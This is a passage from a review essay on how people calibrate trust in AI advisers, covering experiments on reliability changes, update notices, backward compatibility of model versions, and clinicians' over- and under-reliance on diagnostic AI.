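Trust ratings give some indication of who relies on a tool. In a German experiment with 131 people, Peters and Scharlau (2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*) found a correlation of 0.43 between a person's average trust rating and how often they switched to the AI's answer. A survey may therefore be better at identifying who in a group relies on the AI more than at detecting when the whole group's habits change.

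### Recovery after a bad period

The students in the ship experiments still underestimated an aid some time after it had recovered from a bad period. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, found a better recovery in an online experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task, where the advice was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Participants believed the advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Trust, behaviour and the adviser's perceived reliability all rose, fell and then recovered.

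People trusted the expert more than the AI and the AI more than the novice, but they forgave all three to a similar degree, so a special intolerance of machine error cannot explain much in this experiment. Participants had also seen all three perform perfectly before making any errors, which gave these advisers an advantage over the Dalhousie aid that started out no better than a coin toss.

Peters and Scharlau studied a longer decline. Their participants either sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether images were real or AI-generated. They classified 216 images alone and, at least a day later, classified them again with simulated AI advice. The advice was about 90% reliable for the first 72 images, then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

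The researchers measured performance by *d′*, a score for how well a person tells two categories apart, where zero means guessing. It was about 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. These scores are roughly what we would expect if people followed the advice at the same rate throughout, and Peters and Scharlau conclude that the bad period did not change how people used it. This served the participants well because the AI recovered, but it would have hurt their performance if the AI had stayed at 45%.

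The trust ratings from this experiment are hard to use because the paper's abstract contradicts its discussion and conclusion. According to the abstract, trust rose after the advice got worse, but according to the discussion and conclusion, it fell and did not recover. The discussion also states that the ratings changed little when reliability dropped from 90% to 75%, and changed substantially only after it had fallen further.

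Half of the experiment tested whether a warning helps. Some participants read once, at the start, that the AI was good but that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Others read a more neutral description. The warning did little to make people more selective. It hardly reduced the harm from wrong advice, and people who read it gained slightly less from correct advice. They accepted 77% of the advice overall, compared with 78% in the other group.

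Participants were already somewhat selective. When the AI contradicted the answer they had given in the earlier session, they switched to its answer about 74% of the time if it was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong. Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the AI, since people do not always classify an image the same way twice.

### When errors happen and how serious they are

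An average reliability figure leaves out the order of the errors and how much harm they could do. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw an AI classify 14 images and then rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The AI either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous.

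Average trust was 3.03 after severe errors and 3.27 after minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image. Individual comparisons were significant only in the military setting, where a severe error at the end lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error. When the researchers left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant, although severity and timing each still affected trust.

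The timing effect would follow if people gave more weight to recent cases. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.2, the last of 14 outcomes would count for 20% of the estimate and the first for about 1%. This weighting is a mistake if the tool hasn't changed, because an error is then equally informative wherever it falls among the 14. But for someone who suspects that an update has just made the tool worse, the latest error is more informative than an old one.

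The effect of severity is easier to defend. Under the checking rule, the more harm an uncaught error would do, the more reliable a tool must be before people can stop checking it. A doctor may learn from a severe mistake how much harm an error can do, even if the mistake barely changes the doctor's estimate of the error rate. Trusting the tool less afterwards could be good judgment, provided that the doctor checks it more and doesn't abandon it while it is still useful.

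Studies disagree about whether early or late errors damage trust more. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a project led by Antino Kim, found that early errors do more damage, even if the AI is accurate afterwards. Student research from the Berlin University Alliance also found, as Freel and colleagues did, that late errors damage ratings more, but it found no significant difference in how far people followed the advice. A rating taken moments after the last error probably exaggerates that error's importance. Early errors could still matter more in the long run if they put people off using the tool, but an experiment that ends after 14 images cannot test this.

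### One AI used for several tasks

A first impression can come from a different task. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues described earlier, an estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task raised the opening estimate on the next by 3 to 4 points, depending on the statistical method. People also chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, over 7,200 rounds.

Some of this carry-over could reflect a general inclination to trust automation, since people with more of it started with higher estimates. But the researchers had randomised the order of the tasks, and the assistant's actual reliability on one task also predicted people's opening estimates on the next. It no longer predicted them once the analysis included people's closing estimates from the earlier task, which suggests that the assistant's reliability affected later estimates by shaping people's impression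 of it.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since someone who knows little about an AI can reasonably guess that a version that does well at one job will do better than average at another. The guess is risky, though, because AI abilities can be uneven. The assistant's good record at answering questions about pictures made people more optimistic about its grammar checking, where it was wrong 70% of the time.

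In this experiment, unlike in the Dalhousie studies, people's estimates of the AI predicted whether they delegated to it. People who were more confident in their own ability delegated less. Among people with equal confidence in themselves, an estimate 20 points higher would raise the chance of handing a question to the AI from 50% to about 59%.

These figures give a rough estimate of the spillover. Suppose a doctor thinks a chatbot is 85% reliable at writing letters rather than 45%. At 3 points per 10, the doctor's initial estimate of its reliability on drug interactions would be 12 points higher, and the chance of accepting an answer without working it out independently might rise from 50% to 56%. That is a modest increase in premature reliance for one decision, but it would affect every new use of the chatbot.

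### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Change in reliability | Correct answers shown | What people reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues, from 50% | Gradual rise | No | Trust rating | Fell |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, from 70% | Gradual rise | No | Trust rating | Rose, then levelled off |
| *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* | Gradual rise or fall | No | Trust rating | Flat, while switching changed |
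| Holland and Neyedli | Gradual rise or fall | Yes | Trust rating | Flat, but higher after a reliable start |
| Strickland and colleagues | Sudden rises and falls | Yes | Chance that the next answer is right | Followed reliability with a lag |

Whether people's ratings change with the aid's reliability probably depends most on what they are asked to report. To estimate the chance that the next answer is right, they have to think about the aid's record. If they are asked how far they agree that they "can trust" the aid, they may report a general attitude, or whether it is good enough for the job. Holland and Neyedli showed participants every outcome, as the ship experiments did, but their participants' ratings still stayed flat, so a lack of information cannot be the only reason ratings fail to move.

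Feedback still matters for estimates and behaviour, since people cannot respond to an improvement they cannot see. Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that higher accuracy often fails to restore trust fully and can help only if users can detect it, which may take expertise they lack.

Starting reliability affected ratings in two of the Dalhousie studies but not in the third, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. In that study, people who started with a perfect aid gave no higher ratings than those whose aid was initially no more accurate than a coin toss. Holland, Perry and Neyedli suspect that committing to an answer before seeing the advice changes how people perceive it. If they are right, this would be a problem for the whole field, because the standard measures of reliance require people to commit first.

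The speed of the change is the hardest factor to judge. The jumps in the ship experiments were mostly larger than the 10-point steps at Dalhousie, and a larger jump is easier to notice. But the ship experiments also differed in their participants, task and question. None of these studies varied the speed alone. To settle the matter, researchers could give everyone the same aid, change its reliability either suddenly or in steps, show the outcomes to only half of the participants, and collect ratings, probability estimates and decisions from all of them.

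The evidence so far suggests that people can revise their estimates of a tool's reliability and change how they use it within a few dozen cases if they see the outcomes. Their general statements of trust may change much later, or not at all.

### From lay participants to professionals

Students and online workers have little at stake when they judge the colour of squares. Peters and Scharlau paid bonuses to their best performers to create some risk, but acknowledge that law, finance and medicine involve much more. A doctor responsible for a patient may check more advice than these participants would, so laboratory results could overstate premature reliance among professionals.

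These experiments may also understate lingering distrust. Participants saw the aid's answer every time, so even those who had given up on it saw some of its later successes, whereas a doctor who gives up on a chatbot stops opening it. The experiments also fit hundreds of cases into a single sitting. A doctor may go days between uses and may hear about a new version from colleagues before trying it, and the experiments cannot show whether an impression fades or becomes firmer over those gaps.

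Expertise could help or hinder people in judging whether a tool's reliability has changed. Without feedback, skilled people learn more about the tool from how often it agrees with them. If the tool's accuracy improves from 50% to 100%, someone who is right 95% of the time sees agreement rise from 50% to 95%, a much clearer signal than the rise to 70% in the earlier example.

The advantage shrinks once the tool overtakes the expert. For example, a doctor might be right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question while a tool improves from 95% to 99%. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in about 11 cases in 100 instead of 14, but the share of disagreements in which the tool is right rises from about two-thirds to more than nine-tenths. A doctor who never learns the outcomes would see only the small drop in disagreements, could easily overlook it, and might keep overruling the tool just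 as often.

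## Experiments on feedback, warnings and software updates

A doctor who rarely learns how cases turn out needs another sign that a tool has become better or worse. Experimenters have tried showing people the correct answers, warning them about a tool's limits, prompting them to question its advice, and telling them about updates. Showing the correct answers helps most, but doctors often wait a long time for them or never get them.

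### Advisers with good and bad records

Cameron Jones and colleagues studied feedback in four experiments with chatbots, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In three of them, American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The experimenters told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group, it defended the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the experimenters recorded how often participants switched.

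| Fifth question | Correct answers shown | Switched after the assistant was right four times | Switched after it was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the person felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the person felt unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| The one the person was surest of and had got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| The one the person was surest of and had got right | No | 38% | 48% |

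The assistant's record made a large difference when people saw the correct answers, but no detectable difference when they did not. The gap in the latter case, between 38% and 48%, could easily be due to chance.

The 67% measures people following bad advice, because on the questions they were surest of, they had started out right and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The assistant gave four good answers and then a bad one, which is roughly how a sudden bad update would look to a user. Feedback on the four successes made people easier to mislead. Those who had seen the successes confirmed kept their own right answer only 33% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had not been shown the correct answers.

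This may be reasonable. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose someone knew their own error rate and estimated the assistant's reliability by Bayesian counting, starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After four real successes, the estimate would be 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the person's errors and the assistant's are unrelated, the assistant should be right in about 80% of their disagreements, so switching to its answer is sensible. After four failures instead, the assistant would be right in only 14% of disagreements by the same calculation.

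The 61% is harder to justify. These participants had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still let it change their minds when they felt unsure. Their ratings reflected the assistant's record better than their behaviour did, whereas in the Dalhousie experiments people's use of advice changed while their trust ratings stayed flat.

People without feedback still rejected many false claims. In the first four conversations of one experiment, they came to agree with the assistant in 81% of disagreements where it was right and 48% where it was wrong. But they did not then treat the assistant as unreliable. A doctor who overrules a chatbot on one case may similarly trust it just as much on the next, unless something confirms that the chatbot was wrong.

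The remaining experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them saw the correct answers. In the first conversation, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the chatbot changed people's minds in 83% of disagreements and the human advisers in 50%. The chatbot's rate was 90% after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose trust rather than gain it.

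The starting point is clearly high, but the evidence that a good record adds little is weaker. The advisers were right far more often in the first conversations than in the last, which made them more convincing at the start. In a fairer comparison, where the adviser was equally likely to be right or wrong each time, the chatbot's figure began at 74%. A good record then raised it by 16 points and a mixed one lowered it by 19, so people may respond to good and bad evidence about equally.

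These assistants were instructed to persuade, and participants were not paid for accuracy, so the rates of switching are probably higher than in ordinary use. On the questions people were surest of, a conversation with the assistant changed their answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a one-line recommendation. Wrong advice from a chatbot that can give arguments for it may therefore do more damage than a wrong alert. Participants who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, although these were mostly students, not professionals.

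### Confidence scores that mislead

Many tools show a confidence level with each answer, and a new version may change what that level means. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people learned to correct for an overconfident AI while receiving immediate feedback. With the same feedback, others adapted to an underconfident AI, and their share of correct judgments rose from 62% to 88% over 50 cases.

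The learning rates in this experiment depended on which outcomes were surprising. People adjusted their general trust more after errors than after successes when the AI was overconfident (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29), and more after successes than after errors when it was underconfident (0.51 and 0.14). This counts against the idea that people always learn more from a machine's errors than from its successes.

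The conditions favoured learning. The distortion stayed the same throughout, the correct answer appeared immediately, and the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or absent.

A brief period of misleading confidence can do lasting damage to trust, even when people see every outcome. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw an AI's answers to 60 invented questions and its stated confidence in each. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide. For one group, however, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with high confidence.

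People who had seen the five errors then bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents among people who had not. In a related comparison of the last 20 questions, people who had seen the errors judged the AI's answers almost as well as those who had not (90% correct against 92%), but still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). The gap in bets was no smaller than it had been up to question 40. Under a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03, more than half of the effect should have disappeared by then.

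This looks like lingering distrust, although some caution was reasonable because participants could not rule out that an AI that had been confidently wrong five times in a row would do it again. The caution still cost them money. People who had seen the five errors went on to earn about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for those who had not.

### Warnings, examples and prompts

If people cannot see outcomes, developers might still tell them what to expect. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 lay people in the UK. Each person saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result. They rated each assessment and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimators, but never learned the correct diagnosis.

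Before starting, one group saw no examples of the AI's work. Three other groups saw examples in which it was confident, examples in which it was unsure, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. The examples alone made no reliable difference to how well people's ratings matched the AI's performance. Telling people about the AI's sensitivity to small changes had a small effect on their ratings of individual cases, but this effect appeared in only some of the analyses and did not extend to their general trust in the system.

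The researchers also conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. Which of five sets of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case ratings were calibrated, while the introduction added about 3%. But calibration was measured as the distance between a person's rating and a benchmark, and several benchmarks differed between sets. The distances would therefore have differed between sets even if everyone had rated every set at 70%.

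The ratings are a better guide to whether people noticed. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in case ratings and 0.2% of the variation in general trust. People may have learned a little about the AI's performance, but far less than the 31% suggests. Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although they could not fit a reliable model to test this directly.

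A warning to stay cautious also had little effect in Peters and Scharlau's experiment. This is understandable, because a general warning does not identify which answers are wrong. People who respond by distrusting all the advice a little more will reject some good advice as well as some bad.

Researchers in Japan tried prompting physicians to think about the AI's reliability on each case. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians. Each read 20 case histories based on real patients, with ten possible diagnoses per case from AI Monshin, a program that more than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities use to take histories. They had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own.

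As "trust calibration", half of the physicians were asked with each case whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list. They were not trained, shown outcomes or told how often the lists were right. Their diagnostic accuracy was 41.5%, compared with 46% among those not asked, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The physicians' answers to the question show why it did not help. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half of the cases. The physicians recognised it 87% of the time when it was there, but noticed only 36% of the time when it was missing. They approved about three-quarters of the lists overall, so the question gave them a chance to doubt the AI but no way to tell when they should. Afterwards, those who had answered the question estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, against 45% in the other group. That difference could also be due to chance, but it gives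 no reason to think that the question made physicians more sceptical.

Physicians who judged a list correctly were much more likely to diagnose the case correctly, and Sakamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that better calibration could improve diagnosis. However, a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list, so the link may just reflect medical knowledge. The study was also small and could reliably detect only improvements of about 15 percentage points or more. The researchers estimate that a proper trial would need 158 participants.

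### Announcing an update

An update notice gives people a specific reason to revise their opinion of an AI, and it can have a large effect. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people judged an AI's identifications of either shapes or animals. The AI was about 80% accurate for the first ten pictures, 20% for the next ten and 80% for the last ten. Nobody saw the correct answers, but half of the pictures showed things everyone knows, such as rectangles and cats.

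Before the last ten pictures, some participants saw a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or reported that its underlying model had been updated. Others saw no message. Trust recovered most after the update notice, rising above its starting level. One participant explained, "I assumed the updated model would produce more accurate judgements." The apology produced the second-largest recovery. The promise worked no better than no message, and trust was lowest after the denial.

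After the messages, the AI was equally accurate for everyone, but in both tasks trust was about 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale among people who saw the short update notice than among those who saw no message. The ten bad pictures, when accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, had lowered trust by about the same amount, 0.74 points in one task and 0.70 in the other.

The AI in this experiment had improved. The same notice could have raised trust just as much if the update had made the AI worse, but Pareek and colleagues did not test that. A notice can help doctors who still distrust an AI that has since improved, but it can also encourage doctors to rely on a new version before anyone has checked it. A rule requiring developers to announce updates would therefore do little to calibrate trust unless the announcements also described where the new version was better and worse.

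Showing people what has changed works better than only telling them that something has. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people to correct a simulated agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the program selected a new version, which could be better or worse than the old one. Some people only read that the agent had been updated. Others watched the two versions side by side on the board they had just used, on a random board, or on the board where the versions' scores differed most.

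People who saw the board with the biggest difference were better at telling whether an update had helped. The advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. People otherwise tended to miss this because they assumed their corrections had improved the agent. The researchers had warned those who watched a comparison that updates could do harm, so the general warning was not enough.

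A medical version of this demonstration would be harder to build. People watching the agents knew the scoring rules and could see which one did better, but doctors shown two different diagnoses can't tell from those alone which is right, so the developer would have to supply cases with known answers. Choosing the largest difference could also mislead doctors. If a new version were slightly better on 17 kinds of case and much worse on one, doctors who saw only that one would learn where to be careful but get the wrong impression of the update as a whole.

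### Better versions with new errors

An update can lead a careful user to make mistakes even when it makes the AI more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor using a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps trusting its predictions for those patients.

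Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a *compatibility score*. Of the cases that the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 90, but the new one fails on 6 of the 80 that the old one got right. Its compatibility score is then 74/80, or 92.5%, and it corrects 16 of the old version's 20 errors. Suppose also that a user has learned which 80 cases the old version gets right, checks only the other 20, and catches every error there. This user misses no errors before the update and 6 after it, even though the AI's total errors fall from 20 to 10.

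If a check takes 5 minutes and an undetected error wastes 100, the user spent 100 minutes checking 20 cases before the update and lost no time to errors. With the same habits after the update, they still spend 100 minutes on checks but also lose 600 minutes to errors. For this user, the compatibility score is also the new version's reliability on the cases they no longer check. That score is 92.5%, below the checking rule's 95% threshold, so they ought to start checking those cases again.

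Until the user learns where the new errors are, the best policy is to check all 100 cases. This takes 500 minutes, five times as long as with the old version, even though the new version is better. If the 10 remaining errors belong to a recognisable kind of case, the user can eventually check only those, which takes 50 minutes, half the old time. Whether the update was worthwhile depends on how long the user takes to learn to recognise them, and on whether the developer replaces the new version first.

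Bansal and colleagues observed the same disruption in a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for working out the answer themselves. Always accepting the advice would earn nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning which objects the AI tended to get wrong, such as blue squares.

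Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for some workers. They earned more than workers whose AI stayed at 80% if the update only narrowed the old pattern of errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, but less if it introduced errors on other objects. Workers who faced these new errors saw the result of every decision and did adapt, but relearning cost them more than the extra accuracy earned them.

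Developers cannot assume that a more accurate version of a model will be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 records and then on 5,000. Accuracy rose every time, but the compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score was for one of the models predicting hospital deaths. Most updates involve a much smaller change than this increase in training data, so we can probably learn little from these figures about the medical tools now in use.

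Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors that the previous version did not make. In these tests they could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point each further gain reduced accuracy more. The penalty protects users whose habits suit the old version, but it does not help a doctor who has given up on the tool. That doctor has no habits to disrupt and will not see that the new version has fixed earlier errors.

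### Doing without the correct answers

None of these experiments shows people getting better at judging an AI's answers unless someone supplied the truth in some form. Compatible updates come closest to working without it because users don't have to do anything, but the developer still needs cases with known answers to train and test the updates. Even full feedback is not always enough. Trust ratings stayed flat despite it in the 2025 Dalhousie study, and people in the betting game stayed cautious long after the AI's reliability had recovered.

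People who get no feedback can still learn about an AI's reliability from questions they can already answer. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, the odds that people accepted the AI's answer about an unfamiliar shape or animal were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. But they judged its answers on unfamiliar pictures correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. They relied on the latest familiar picture, although the whole series would have been more informative. They would have done better by accepting every answer in the periods when the AI was reliable and none in the period when it was unreliable.

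A doctor could use the same idea more systematically by keeping 20 old cases with known outcomes and running them through each new version. Suppose the doctor resumes checking the AI's advice whenever the new version gets two or more of them wrong. If an update has cut reliability from 98% to 85%, this test detects the drop 82% of the time. If reliability is still 98%, it gives a false alarm 6% of the time. The doctor has the result on the day of the update instead of waiting months for new outcomes.

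The test can also help correct lingering distrust. A doctor who stopped using a tool when it was 85% reliable could try the current version on the same 20 cases. A version that had become 98% reliable would pass 94% of the time, while one that had not improved would pass only 18% of the time. The cases have to resemble the doctor's current patients, and the developer must not have used them in training. Twenty cases are too few to detect small differences in reliability, since a version that is 95% reliable would pass about 74% of the time.

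## Experiments with clinicians who receive right and wrong advice

When the correct diagnosis was missing from the AI's list, the Japanese physicians in an experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues noticed only about a third of the time. In other experiments, clinicians often accepted wrong advice and also often rejected advice that was right.

Researchers knew before chatbots arrived that wrong advice could do harm. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate under both labels. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) takes such evidence to mean that over-reliance reflects how clinicians use any advice when they are uncertain. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered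 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that visual explanations of the recommendations did not remove the harm.

### Dermatology questions with cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed counts of both mistakes. The researchers recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology, and asked each of them 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts, and the passages it cited. The physician judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The physicians never learned which answers were right, and the invitation did not mention that some of the advice would be wrong.

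Over the 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) and kept 64.6% of their right ones when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They were therefore selective about the advice, but still made each kind of mistake in about 35% of the cases where it was possible.

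The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, which is the score physicians would have reached by always following it. They therefore had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They failed to adopt a right answer 61 times and gave up a right answer after wrong advice 17 times. (In six other cases they abandoned a right answer that CORA had agreed with, so bad advice was not the cause.) Despite the paper's title, under-reliance lost these physicians more than three times as many correct answers as false reliance did.

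The cited passages made a large difference to what physicians did:

| | A passage seemed to support CORA's answer | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Relative self-reliance was therefore 92% when no passage seemed to support the wrong answer, but 34.8% when one did. Once physicians thought a passage supported CORA, they were almost as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. A passage about the right disease or drug could look like evidence for an answer it did not establish.

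Citations were still a useful clue. Among the cases in the table, CORA was right 84% of the time when a passage seemed to support its answer and 67% of the time when none did. A physician who knew those figures, and had no other reason to prefer either answer, should have switched to CORA's answer in both situations. When no passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians mostly kept their own, and they ended up right in only 40 of those 75 cases.

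The citations may not have caused the switching. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages generously. The 34.8% figure also rests on 23 decisions, and its margin of error runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose experiments that vary the answer's correctness and the citation's quality separately. The study also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook the passages came from, and doctors might defer even more if they saw a well-known guideline cited.

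CORA's advice came from Llama-4 Scout, a much weaker model than today's best. The researchers chose it because a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep the version fixed. When it had to write out answers to questions drawn from recent case reports, CORA got 62% right with this model and 80% with OpenAI's GPT-5, which is also no longer new. Fixing the version protects doctors from unannounced changes, but their tool then falls further behind newer models.

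With GPT-5, CORA answered 93% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If the physicians had used that version with the same habits, and its remaining errors had followed the same pattern, their final accuracy would have risen only from 82.6% to about 85%, and they would have trailed the AI by nearly 8 points instead of 5. The study is good evidence of how these physicians treated a moderately reliable adviser, but their 64% rate of accepting correct advice could already be too low for a better one.

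### Deliberately wrong advice

CORA's errors arose naturally. Other researchers plant errors, which gives them more cases of wrong advice to study but makes the adviser unrealistically poor. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating an AI's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

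Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The flawed set also reduced the share of cases in which the physician's first-choice diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. The averages for the flawed set include three cases with good advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, and all six cases were about equally hard, physicians scored about 62% on both measures when the advice was wrong. Many must have rejected the errors or never consulted the recommendation.

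However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without AI. Some of the difference must come from good advice helping the physicians who received it, so the difference overstates how far bad advice pushed the others below their own ability. Sánchez points out that the trial also had no untrained group. It shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not whether the course helped.

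Two studies that also measured performance without AI suggest that wrong AI advice makes clinicians less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. The other study, which Sánchez describes, tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On examinations where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. In these cases the AI gave no warning, so the readers had nothing specific to check.

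Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but even very experienced ones are often misled. Sánchez also reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

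This experiment comes closest to showing how clinicians react when a tool gets worse after a good start. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A radiologist who recognised the first ten as correct, and used Bayesian counting starting from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, would have estimated the AI's reliability at 11 out of 12, or 92%. That can explain why radiologists trusted the first wrong suggestion, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the images showed. Because they could see the mammograms, their mistakes fit the definition of automation bias. The overall averages don't show whether the radiologists became warier as the errors accumulated, as a doctor would need to after an update that made the tool worse.

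An error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of tools in clinical use, as Sánchez warns, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The error rate in the Pakistani trial was even higher. At such rates, a doctor should check every answer, almost regardless of how one weighs the effort of checking against the harm of missed errors. These experiments therefore show that clinicians can rely far too much on AI advice, but not how often they do so in practice.

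### Differences between individuals

People also use the same advice differently, which the averages don't show. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) studied nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician. In each of three stages, all ten looked at 65 ultrasound images of fetuses and estimated how far the pregnancy had advanced. They worked alone in the first stage, saw an AI model's estimate in the second, and in the third also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with scans from the model's training data.

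Seeing the model's estimates reduced participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone was off by an average of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better to copy its answer.

With the estimates alone, participants agreed with the model on 70% of the images on average, though one agreed on only 29% and two agreed on every image. Adding explanations raised one participant's agreement from 49% to 98% and lowered another's from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found nothing they could have known in advance, such as age, clinical experience or prior opinion of AI, that predicted who would benefit from the explanations.

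An update would affect these sonographers very differently. Someone who adopts every estimate immediately gets the full benefit of a better version or the full harm of a worse one, without having learned anything about the new version. Someone who agrees with the tool 29% of the time is partly protected from a bad update but gains much less from a good one. A hospital that knew only the 70% average could not tell how many of its staff behaved in each way, and ten participants are too few to estimate those proportions for sonographers in general.

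The researchers also classified each decision by whether the participant relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were. In the third stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This is surprising because the participants had not trained to judge the age of a fetus by eye, and so had reason to defer to the model. Although the model made their estimates much better, after the study they were less comfortable with the idea of using one like it in their own practice, with average agreement falling from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale.

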